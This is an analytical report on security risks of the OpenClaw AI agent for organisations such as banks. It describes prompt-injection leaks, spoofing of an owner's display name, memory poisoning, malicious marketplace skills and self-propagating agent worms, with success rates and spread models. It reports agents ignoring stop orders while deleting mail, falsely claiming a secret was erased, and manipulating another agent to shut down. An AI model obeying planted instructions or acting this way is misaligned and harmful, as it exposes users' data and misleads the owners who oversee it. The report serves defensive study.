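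Many providers offer a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which they promise not to store requests. Moore found that this promise didn't always hold. A Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened secret links from more than half of the requests sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked for no retention, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. An automated system can open a link without anyone reading it, but at least one of the links ended up in a company's internal chat in China. Some American hosts resold the same laboratory's models, and requests sent through them led to the same visits to the links. A customer with an American supplier may therefore not know which country its data reaches.

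Moore's findings mostly concern intermediaries and smaller hosts, and he advises companies to run models on their own machines or deal directly with a major provider. His test is therefore weak evidence against a bank's direct contract with a company such as Anthropic. In response to the results, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, dropped three providers and removed 125 connections from its no-retention list, some as a precaution, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

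A company can find out that an agent is in use. The security firm CrowdStrike detects OpenClaw from its DNS requests, which also show which outside models it may be using (*What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*). But requests to a model are encrypted, so someone monitoring the network can't easily tell whether one contains a password.

### Answers to the wrong person

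Sometimes a stranger can get private data by asking the agent for it, and the agent discloses it in an ordinary chat reply. For this to happen, the agent must have access to the data and a channel where it answers people other than its owner.

In *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, João Cruz, a researcher at the security ratings firm Bitsight, describes getting his Anthropic key from his own copy of OpenClaw. He first asked for the configuration file. The reply didn't include the key, so he asked for it directly. The agent ran a series of commands to search settings files and environment variables, found the key and gave it to him. Cruz was the owner, so obeying him was arguably correct, but the agent might have done the same for anyone it took for the owner.

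OpenClaw has often failed to identify who is messaging it. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 security advisories filed between January and April 2026 and placed 119 of them in the part of the software that receives chat messages. A recurring cause was that OpenClaw checked senders by details that people can change on the chat platform. For instance, if the check accepts the owner's display name, a stranger can pass it by adopting that name.

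### A leak in an invented office

Suppose Nadia, who does the accounts at a furniture importer, asks her agent to answer this week's questions from suppliers. One email comes from a thief who poses as a supplier and asks about a late payment. Below the question, the thief has added an instruction in white type to attach the staff salary list "for the audit".

| Step | Permission the agent uses | What the logs show |
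|---|---|---|
| It opens the email | Read the accounts inbox | Nadia's account reads a new message |
| It looks up the payment | Read the invoices folder | Nadia's account opens an invoice |
| It fetches the salary list | Read the payroll folder | Nadia's account opens a file it opens every month |
| It replies with the list attached | Send mail outside the company | Nadia's account answers a supplier |

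The agent needed three of these permissions for the job. It had access to the payroll folder only because Nadia pays the salaries and the agent runs under her account. Without that access, the leak would have failed at the third step, and the suppliers would still have received their answers.

Taking away the agent's permission to send mail would also have stopped the leak, but then Nadia would have to send every reply herself. A rule that the agent may write only to people who wrote first would not have stopped it, because the thief wrote first. Blocking the agent's access to the payroll folder protects only the payroll. The thief could have asked instead for other suppliers' bank details, which are in the invoices folder that the agent has to read.

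### What thieves have taken

Most of the published attacks, including EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the link-preview attack, were demonstrations by researchers, and the published accounts name no victims. The screenshots on GitHub and the passwords sent to an AI service were real leaks of private data, but they were accidental.

Moore's experiment detected thieves at work, but they had broken into hosting companies and hadn't needed to mislead an agent. OpenRouter notified customers who might have been affected, without naming them.

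The closest case to data theft by planted text is an attack on users of Cline, a coding assistant, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes. In January 2026 an attacker put an instruction into the title of a bug report, which an AI agent at Cline then read. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a harmful package into an official update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Krebs on Security reports no stolen data. Malicious skills do steal passwords, but they use ordinary malware to do it.

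None of these accounts names a company that lost data because an outsider's text misled its office agent. Security firms would gain a lot of attention by reporting such a case, so the lack of one suggests that these thefts were still rare. This evidence is weak, because a theft that looks like a reply to a supplier's email may never be discovered.

### Control panels open to the internet

A thief doesn't need to plant text if the owner has left the agent's control panel exposed. The panel is a web page where the owner chats with OpenClaw and changes its settings. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, reported on X that a cursory search had turned up hundreds of exposed OpenClaw servers, and Krebs on Security relays his findings. Through a badly configured panel, an outsider could read every credential the agent used, along with months of private messages and attachments from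 all the connected chat apps. They could also message the owner's contacts in the owner's name, or change what the owner saw. They could copy data out through the agent's existing connections, which would again look like normal traffic.

By default, the panel accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Owners open it because they want to reach their agent from anywhere. According to Cruz, an owner typically rents a cloud server, sets OpenClaw to accept outside connections and gets a security error. Some owners then put a second program in front of OpenClaw to forward visitors' requests. Every request then appears to come from the computer OpenClaw runs on, and the panel may open without a password. Other owners turn off one of the security checks. OpenClaw still prompts them to set a password or token, but in Cruz's test it accepted the single letter "a".

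Several security firms scanned the internet for these panels in early 2026.

| Firm | When | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitsight | 27 January | 679 | Copies of OpenClaw seen that day |
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Web pages with the panel's title |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | 31,674 | Different copies seen over the whole period |
| SecurityScorecard | About 9 February | 40,214 | Copies, on 28,663 internet addresses |

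TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* presents Bitsight's exact figures as growth from one date to the other. Cruz's account suggests that this overstates the rise, because he scanned OpenClaw's usual port, or connection point, every day and added up all the different copies he had seen. Some of those 31,674 had probably gone offline by 8 February. OpenClaw still spread fast. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports a rise from about 1,000 copies to over 21,000 in less than a week.

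The firms also used different methods. Censys searched for page titles with the older names, Moltbot and Clawdbot, while Bitsight searched for all three names but only on the usual port. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives two numbers from SecurityScorecard because one internet address can host several copies. These numbers also changed quickly, since the firm refreshed its public dashboard every 15 minutes. Penligent's *The headline is about infrastructure, not autonomy* gives the firm's count as 42,900 addresses, also from research dated 9 February. The highest figure, about 500,000 in late March, comes from *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, which cites other reports for it.

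All of these firms sell security services, so they benefit from reporting large numbers. But their early February counts came from separate scans and are within a factor of two of each other, which makes a count in the tens of thousands believable.

Censys found that most exposed panels still required a token for access. SecurityScorecard considered 63% of the OpenClaw copies it saw vulnerable, and linked 549 of them to earlier breaches. The link is a correlation, and the breaches may have been unrelated to OpenClaw.

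Very few of the exposed copies of OpenClaw can be traced to banks. In June 2026, Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint* attributed 10 of about 75,000 observations to finance and 19 to government. By the end of July, it attributed 11 to finance and 16 to government, out of about 55,000. These figures are a poor guide to how many bank employees run OpenClaw. Bitsight warns that technology firms are overrepresented because they own the servers that others rent, so a trader's agent on a rented server would be counted under technology. An outside scan also can't find an agent on an office computer behind the bank's firewall.

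### The flaw CVE-2026-25253

Until the end of January 2026, an attacker could take over a private copy of OpenClaw by getting its owner to open a link, even if its panel was kept off the internet. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry titled with the flaw's number in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

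The control panel could take the address of the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that handles connections, from the link that opened the panel. It connected immediately, without checking the address or asking the owner, and sent the stored token that proves the owner's identity. If the link named a thief's server, the thief received the token and could use it to log in to the real gateway, switch off the sandbox and run commands on the computer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) adds that this worked even if OpenClaw accepted connections only from its own machine, because the owner's browser, running on that machine, made the connection. MITRE says the full attack takes milliseconds.

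OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January (The Hacker News, 2026), a few days before the details became public. On 3 February, the American cybersecurity agency CISA rated the possible damage as total but knew only of proof-of-concept attacks (GCVE, 2026). The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* also found no confirmed widespread exploitation.

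The fix protects only those who install it. In early February, Cruz was surprised to see more and more new copies of Moltbot, the version from before the last name change. Those copies probably still had the flaw.

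## What the power to change files adds

Besides leaking the owner's files, which leaves them unchanged, an agent with write access may delete them, change what they record, or rewrite the instructions it will follow in later sessions.

### A deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about what happened next. The agent began moving old mail to the trash in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she sent it four messages from her phone, first asking what it was doing and then telling it to stop, but the deletions continued. She ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and killed every process on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini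 Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation gets too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. Her instruction to wait was in one of those parts, and the summary left it out, so the model still had a cleanup to finish but no longer had the instruction to wait.

Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Only the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. A bank that tests an agent on a few hundred sample records could be misled in the same way.

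When Yue confronted the agent afterwards, it said it had violated her rule and wouldn't do so again. That promise is unreliable because the rule would carry over to a later session only if the software had saved it. Unlike OpenClaw, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent usually asks for approval before steps such as sending an email, according to Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*.

All of this comes from Yue's own account and screenshots, and it is uncertain how much mail the agent deleted. Goldman writes that it deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) report hundreds of emails. Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so she could probably have restored much of it, but files that an agent deletes with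 a direct command to the operating system usually skip the trash.

Long jobs make such mistakes more likely. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system that gets 95% of steps right "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing all 20 steps without one is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A user can still catch an error when reading an agent's draft, but if the agent changes files itself, the error has taken effect before the user can review it.

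### Six agents and twenty testers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a broader set of failures. They ran six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, an email account and access to a Discord chat server. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any command and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. For two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers from the laboratory and its collaborators talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

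In one test, a researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent she didn't own, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting individual messages. She kept pressing, and after she confirmed the request twice, Ash reset its whole email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then found the email still in the mailbox at the mail provider. The paper later says that Ash deleted the owner's "entire mail server", but by its own account only the local setup was lost, and the owner reinstalled it by hand.

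Another researcher complained that Ash had named people from the laboratory in a public post. The researcher rejected each remedy as too small until Ash had removed names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory and agreed to leave the server. Ash stayed only because its owner intervened.

An agent can also make a system unusable by filling it with data. The two Claude agents kept a growing file of their conversations with a researcher who wasn't their owner, without telling the owner. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each then stopped the mail server.

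Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures happen, for which one success is enough. They state that they did not try to estimate how often the failures occur. Nobody can calculate a rate from their cases because they didn't document every failed attempt. For example, several researchers failed to pass themselves off as Ash's owner before one succeeded.

The choice of agents also limits what a bank can learn from the cases. Ash was involved in four of the five main failures that affected files or memory, which may reflect its model, its buggy installation or the attention it got. The testers also had two weeks of friendly access to agents with far wider permissions than a bank should grant. The study is strong evidence that these failures can happen in a working copy of OpenClaw, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

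### False records

Nadia does the accounts at the furniture importer. If a thief's email got her agent to delete the list of suppliers, she would notice the next time she paid one. If the email got the agent to change one supplier's bank account number instead, the list would open as usual, the invoices would match the orders and the totals would add up. Nadia would learn of the change when the real supplier asked why it hadn't been paid.

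A false figure in a report can spread into other reports, which then seem to confirm it. An attacker might also edit a configuration file to raise the amount above which a payment needs a second signature. The change has no visible effect until a large payment goes through with only one signature.

There is less evidence for this kind of harm than for deletion, and in one of the relevant tests the agent refused to cause it. The agent, Jarvis, had already disclosed emails containing its owner's bank account number to a stranger. The stranger then claimed that the number was wrong and asked Jarvis to correct it in the stored email. Jarvis refused through several rounds of argument, partly on the grounds that it should handle emails only through the mail program and never edit the stored files directly. That reason wouldn't apply to a bookkeeping agent, which has a proper tool for changing account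 numbers.

Agents also create false records without an attacker when they report work they haven't done, as Ash did when it reported that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues note that people and other programs may base later decisions on such a report. At a bank, an agent that wrongly reports having deleted a former customer's data would leave the data on the disk and a false entry in the compliance file.

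### Instructions that last

OpenClaw adds a set of workspace files to the model's context on every turn. They hold the agent's operating instructions, its persona, its notes on tools and a profile of the user. The agent can edit all of them, along with its long-term memory. In a memory poisoning attack, an attacker gets harmful text saved in such a file.

Suppose a customer's letter contains a sentence telling the agent to note that copies of all complaints go to a certain address. The agent saves the note to its memory, and the employee deletes the letter. Three weeks later another customer complains, and the software loads the agent's memory, including the note. Nothing marks the note as coming from an outsider. It is stored with notes that came from the employee's own requests, so the model may treat it as the employee's standing instruction.

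OpenClaw can act on a line planted in a file even when nobody is talking to it. By default, it starts a turn every 30 minutes and tells the model to follow a checklist file. During the study, this feature often failed to run because of bugs, which would have hindered an attacker as well as an owner.

One researcher gained lasting control over Ash by proposing that they write a "constitution" for the chat server together. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit it. The researcher then added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways. On one of them, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded it to check the date, it sent another agent a manipulative email to try to make it shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the researcher had put their names on a list of banned members. Anyone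 who inspected Ash's memory would have found only a harmless-looking link, and the researcher could change the orders without touching the memory again.

Taking over the agent's files directly was quicker. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash compared user IDs and refused to cooperate in the channel where it had already become suspicious of the researcher. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the display name as proof of identity. It followed the researcher's orders to wipe the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and it accepted a new name and a new administrator.

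### Skills written by strangers

A user can install lasting instructions without being attacked, by downloading a skill. Skills are therefore a supply-chain risk, meaning that harm can arrive inside a component from an outside supplier. In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on the ClawHub marketplace, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the only file a publisher had to supply was SKILL.md, and that no marketplace tied a skill to a verified identity.

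When the agent uses a skill, it loads SKILL.md into its context. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that this text can direct the agent to run scripts and other tools with its own privileges. An attacker can therefore put harmful instructions in a script, where a virus scanner may recognise them, or write them in ordinary English in SKILL.md.

At Cisco, Chang, Narajala and Habler tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which had reached first place in the marketplace ranking. Their scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical. The skill contained instructions for the agent to send data to the skill author's server without the user noticing, and a prompt injection to make the agent do so without asking. They also found that someone had inflated the skill's ranking. This may have been Jamieson O'Reilly, the security tester who found the exposed control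 panels. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* mentions that he had published a backdoored skill as a demonstration and pushed up its download count, though it doesn't name the skill.

Trend Micro examined 39 skills written by criminals. Each began with a notice that the user must install a program called "OpenClawCLI". The agent opened the website given in the notice and, if the model followed the instructions, ran the installation command there. A fake window then asked for the user's password. The malware collected and uploaded documents, cryptocurrency wallets and the user's stored passwords. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped. GPT-4o, a much older model, either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it.

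This malware did not set itself up to run again after a restart, but other skills make lasting changes. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes one that needs to be used only once to make every later session download and run the attacker's code. Others rewrite the agent's prompt. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, some early skills also scheduled a recurring job on the computer, so the attacker kept access even after the skill was removed.

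Many groups have counted malicious skills. The security firm Koi (2026) published a count and updated it two weeks later. Infosecurity Magazine reports a count by the researcher Paul McCarty, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites one by the Chinese security firm Antiy. Two academic papers, *MalSkills* (2026) and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), searched larger collections with software and checked the results by hand.

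| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | ClawHub, 2,857 skills |
| McCarty | 1–3 February | 386 | ClawHub |
| Antiy | 5 February | At least 1,184 | ClawHub |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | ClawHub, over 10,700 skills |
| *MalSkills* | March | 400 | Seven marketplaces, about 150,000 skills |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 20 April | 627 | ClawHub, 66,157 skills |

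These numbers overlap, so it would be wrong to add them up. Trend Micro's 39 skills, for instance, largely match ones Koi had found. The methods also differ. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 because its researchers lacked the time to check everything their software had flagged. They also counted copies of the same skill separately.

The share of ClawHub skills that were malicious fell from about 12% in Koi's first count to under 1% in April, probably in large part because the marketplace grew so fast. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a claim that over 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub, but the share was less than 8% according to Koi's own figures for 16 February.

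Two accounts had uploaded 88% of the 627 skills found in April. The larger one, hightower6eu, had been in the news since early February for publishing over 300 infected skills, as The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports. Even so, 354 of its skills were still in the April collection. By 15 July ClawHub had removed everything from both accounts. McCarty put the downloads of hightower6eu's skills at almost 7,000 in early February. That figure is a poor guide to the number of victims, because publishers can inflate download counts and some users' models will have refused to follow the skills.

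ClawHub began scanning every skill in February and rescans them daily. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. One contained malware in a file padded with 22 MB of filler to get past the many scanners that skip very large files.

Another of the five, money-radar, posed as an adviser on banks and brokerages for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time after installation. An employee who used such a skill to compare products would get an advertisement that looked like the agent's own research.

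Attackers can also make the skill itself harmful later. In August, the security firm Zenity Labs described copies of legitimate skills that attackers had changed after publication to steal credentials. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. A bank that checks a skill once and then lets it update automatically would miss anything added later.

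### What backups and logs can repair

Backups can restore deleted files, but only if the agent can't access them. An agent that runs under an employee's account can delete any backup that the employee can delete.

Version history keeps each earlier state of a file, with the time of each change. It is more useful than a backup for correcting a false record, because someone can undo a single edit and keep all later changes. Ash's files had such a history, and Ash offered to use it to show exactly what it had removed. The names it had "deleted" were presumably still there, which helps with repair but is a problem for a bank that has to erase a customer's data.

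An attacker may also try to alter the history, and signed logs guard against that. Each entry includes a fingerprint, a short code computed from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, which reveals the change. A signature made with a secret key shows which system wrote the entry. The key has to stay out of the agent's reach, or the agent could sign a forged log.

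But a signature shows only that nobody has changed the entry since the system wrote it. If Nadia's agent enters the thief's account number, the log will show that the number was entered from Nadia's account, and the entry's signature will be valid.

Suppose the agent made that change on 3 March, Nadia paid the supplier on 10 March, and the supplier complained on 2 April. Restoring the backup of 2 March would bring back the right number but wipe out a month of genuine entries. With a version history, Nadia can correct that one line in a minute, but she still has to find every payment made to the false number. Her bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but after three weeks the thief has probably emptied the account.

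## How harmful instructions spread from one agent to another

So far the thief's email to Nadia's agent has harmed only her firm. But her agent also writes to suppliers, and some of them may have agents that read their mail. If the email gets her agent to copy the thief's instruction into everything it sends, the suppliers' agents will receive it from a customer they know. A self-propagating instruction, also called an AI worm, is text that makes an agent pass the same text on to other agents.

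### Three meanings of "viral"

People who call OpenClaw "viral" usually mean that it became popular quickly. Wang and colleagues describe it as one of the fastest-growing open-source frameworks.

The word can also refer to ordinary malware that reaches computers through an agent, as the malicious skills on ClawHub do. In the attack on Cline's users, planted text misled one agent, but thousands of computers then received the harmful package from a software update rather than from each other. A language model can also direct malware. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one such program, which copied itself to about 20 machines on average during a week in a closed test network. Fixing the vulnerabilities it exploited in those machines would stop it, but such fixes don't protect an agent against harmful instructions in an email.

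Self-propagating instructions, the third meaning, don't appear in the press accounts of CNCERT's March 2026 alert. The alert's warning about malicious add-ons concerned ordinary malware, and its example of prompt injection involved only one agent.

### How an instruction copies itself

Nadia's case would go like this:

1. Her agent reads the thief's email and treats part of it as an instruction.
2. The agent does what the thief wants, for example collecting private details from the inbox.
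3. It also copies the instruction into the emails it writes. They come from Nadia's real account, so the suppliers have no reason to distrust them.
4. A supplier's agent reads one of these emails, follows the instruction and copies it into emails to the supplier's own contacts.

The thief only has to send one email. The instruction stops spreading if an agent ignores it or drops the part about copying when rewording the text, or if a person notices the extra text before sending it.

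The instruction can also remain in an agent's memory files and spread in a later session. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) passed such an instruction through three hops between agents built on different software. They withheld detailed success rates while the developers worked on fixes, so readers can't tell from the paper how often this works.

### The first demonstrations

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, a worm named after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The researchers wrote an email assistant that searches a user's old mail and gives the most relevant messages to the model as material for a draft. They then gave the assistant 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company, and added the worm to each mailbox.

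For the worm to spread, the search had to find the malicious email and the model had to copy its instructions word for word into the new draft. Cohen and colleagues also required the draft to contain private data from the user's other emails. When the model received 20 old emails, all three happened in about 20% of replies, so they expect the worm to reach one new user for every five emails. This estimate assumes that the user sends the draft without noticing the copied instructions and private details, and that the recipient uses a similar assistant.

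In a separate test, Morris II passed through 20 mailboxes in a row. It copied itself and collected data more than 90% of the time until the 11th hop, but the success rate fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th. The test assumed that the search always found the malicious email, so it overstates how reliably the worm would spread in an office. Morris II also leaked each user's secrets to whomever that user was writing to, rather than to the attacker. This would embarrass a company, but a thief would earn little from it.

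Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents and infected one agent by replacing its instructions. The agents then talked in random pairs. In the town of 10, every agent was carrying the new instruction by turn 4.7 on average, and in the town of 50 by about turn 11.

Lee and Tiwari conclude that the infection spreads more efficiently in larger populations. But any process that roughly doubles each turn shows this pattern, because five times as many agents need only two or three more doublings. If each agent talks to one partner per turn, even a worm that infects every agent it contacts needs at least four turns to reach 10 agents and six to reach 50.

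Each agent could recall only three memories at a time, and the software chose them partly by how important the model had rated them. The successful worm inflated its own importance rating. In a version of the test without this manipulation, the agents soon stopped recalling the instruction and the number of infected agents fell to zero.

### Tests on newer agents

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the largest experiment with OpenClaw itself. They ran several copies of OpenClaw on one computer, connected by a simulated chat channel, and infected the first by hand. That agent then tried to infect a second in up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each. It could send the instruction directly, recommend a malicious skill, or share a link to a web page containing the instruction.

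An attempt counted as a success only if the victim saved the instruction in its own configuration file, ran the attacker's command after a restart and later passed the instruction on. Across 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
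| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

Four of these models are Chinese and the fifth is Nvidia's, so the results are more relevant to a Chinese agency than to an American bank that uses Claude or GPT. Retries also raised the rates considerably. The first attempt succeeded 54% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 and only 22% against Kimi K2.5.

Zhang and colleagues also let 90 chains run for up to five hops. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 hops, those that used web pages 4.1, and those that relied on direct messages 3.0. Models reword what they copy, and after a few hops an order from a "coordinator" had become a suggestion from a peer. A skill or web page supplies the original text every time, which makes the worm more durable but also gives defenders a single page or skill to block.

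*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests whether an instruction can spread between assistants that never exchange messages. The assistants run in OpenClaw, each with a private memory, and their users share documents. A poisoned report puts an instruction into one assistant's memory. That assistant later copies the instruction into a document it writes, and a colleague's assistant reads the document.

The researchers built 36 simulated workplaces and social groups with 3 to 12 assistants each. In the larger ones, the instruction reached 60–80% of the assistants that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, or at most ten assistants, in chains of up to eight hops. The researchers had tuned the attack to each model beforehand. The assistants sent every new document through the attacker's website, which restored a clean copy of the instruction. If a bank blocked connections to unknown websites, the assistants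 would have to reproduce the instruction from memory, and it would lose some of its content at each hop.

Agents can also spread an idea by persuasion. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, put one infected agent into a team of six that was writing software. The infected agent could only message the others, and each agent had 30 turns. A campaign for whale welfare spread among agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and among those using Gemini 3 Flash. A call for AI systems to dominate humans spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the infected agent could reach only one teammate, who had to persuade the rest, the ideas rarely got past that teammate. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but limited for now.

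### Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum on which AI agents post, comment and vote. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it six weeks later. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts over two million registered agents. Most of them run on OpenClaw, and Schlicht says they check for new posts about every half hour. A worm could spread on Moltbook because its agents regularly read strangers' text and can publish their own.

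*ASTELD* warns that one malicious post on such a forum can reach many agents at once. The post becomes a worm if those agents repost it, because the text then spreads from agent to agent instead of coming only from the attacker.

Most of those new posts would probably attract little attention. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts on Moltbook received 96.64% of all upvotes. Upvotes are only a rough measure of what agents read, but they suggest that an outbreak would depend on a few popular posts. The membership figure is misleading. In February the security firm Wiz found that about 1.5 million registered agents belonged to 17,000 people, or almost 90 agents each. People also wrote or prompted some of the posts that supposedly came from agents.

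Both papers describe how agents behave on Moltbook. Neither measures how far a planted instruction spreads there.

### No confirmed outbreak

No study in this section reports a confirmed case of an instruction spreading itself among real users' agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Morris II proved such a worm feasible but that nobody had observed it on public email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* surveyed 36 attacks that use prompts as malware, and AgentHopper, the worm it describes for coding assistants, was a demonstration. But that survey dates from January 2026, when people were only beginning to adopt OpenClaw. A small outbreak could also go unnoticed, because each copy would travel in an ordinary email from a real account.

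### When an outbreak grows

Whether an instruction spreads or dies out depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects on average. Epidemiologists call this number R. For agents that send messages, a simple version is

R = contacts messaged × share whose agents read the message × success rate.

Suppose each infected agent emails 50 contacts. 10% of the contacts have an agent that reads the email, and the instruction works on 10% of those agents. Each infected agent then infects an average of R = 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 others. Each round of infections is on average half the size of the one before, and the whole outbreak averages 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 agents, including the first.

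If agents read email for half of the contacts, R rises to 2.5, even though the instruction is no more persuasive. The nth round adds R^n agents on average, so the fifth round adds about 98 and brings the total to about 162. If each agent sends its emails at OpenClaw's next half-hourly turn, the five rounds take two and a half hours.

An outbreak can die out by chance even when R is above 1. With R at 2.5, the first agent has an 8% chance of infecting no others (0.95^50), and about one outbreak in ten dies out. Growth also slows once infected agents mostly write to contacts whose agents already carry the instruction.

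R is above 1 only if the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of infecting each one is greater than 1. In the quietest groups simulated in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an assistant received an average of 1.2 documents from others. If each assistant also passed on 1.2 documents, the instruction would have to survive 83% of these exchanges to keep spreading. In the busiest groups, with 4.6 documents per assistant, 22% would be enough. An attack that dies out where assistants share few documents could therefore still spread where they share many.

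Zhang and colleagues use a similar model to project an outbreak among 40,000 copies of OpenClaw. They assume that each infected agent reaches five others per cycle and multiply that number by the success rates they measured, which gives an R between 2.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. Even if owners cleaned 5% of the infected agents in each cycle, at least about 95% of all agents would eventually carry the worm.

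The projected 95% is a worst case. It leaves out the middle factor by assuming that every contact has an agent that reads the message. If only one in five did, R would be below 1 for all five models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the worm would spread more slowly in reality, because other messages would distract the agents and people might step in.

### Which protections lower R

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves R. To stop the hypothetical outbreak with an R of 2.5, a bank would have to cut R by more than 60%.

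| Factor | What lowers it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts messaged | A limit on messages per hour; approval before the agent writes to many people | One forum post or shared document can reach many readers |
| Share whose agents read it | Agents that open mail only when asked; no automatic search through strangers' mail | The message may come from a trusted colleague |
| Success rate | A more resistant model; written warnings; a sandbox | An attacker can keep rewording the message |

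In the example, a limit of ten messages would reduce R from 2.5 to 0.5, even if nobody had recognised the attack.

The evidence on written warnings conflicts. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. But when Zhang and colleagues tested AgentWorm, the most specific warnings they could find in public use reduced the success rate only from 65% to 37%. A reduction of that size would lower R from 2.5 to about 1.4, so the outbreak would still grow. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the gap. In *Mind Viruses*, an agent tries to persuade others to support a cause, while AgentWorm's text looks like routine setup steps. Once the agent has saved those steps in its own instructions, the model may give them as much weight as the warning.

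Zhang and colleagues' worm failed completely when they turned on OpenClaw's sandbox, because the agent could no longer change its real configuration file. Restricting which commands the agent could run stopped the harmful command, but agents still passed the worm on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the restriction. A sandbox would probably not stop a worm like Morris II, which is stored in the mailbox rather than in the configuration file.

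Another approach is to look for the copying itself. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares the model's input with its output and blocks drafts that repeat too much of the input. It caught every copy of Morris II in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless text. At a bank whose agents write 10,000 emails a day, that would mean about 150 daily false alarms.

### Shared models and add-ons

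The simple model treats each infection as independent, which is a poor assumption for a bank that gives every employee the same agent.

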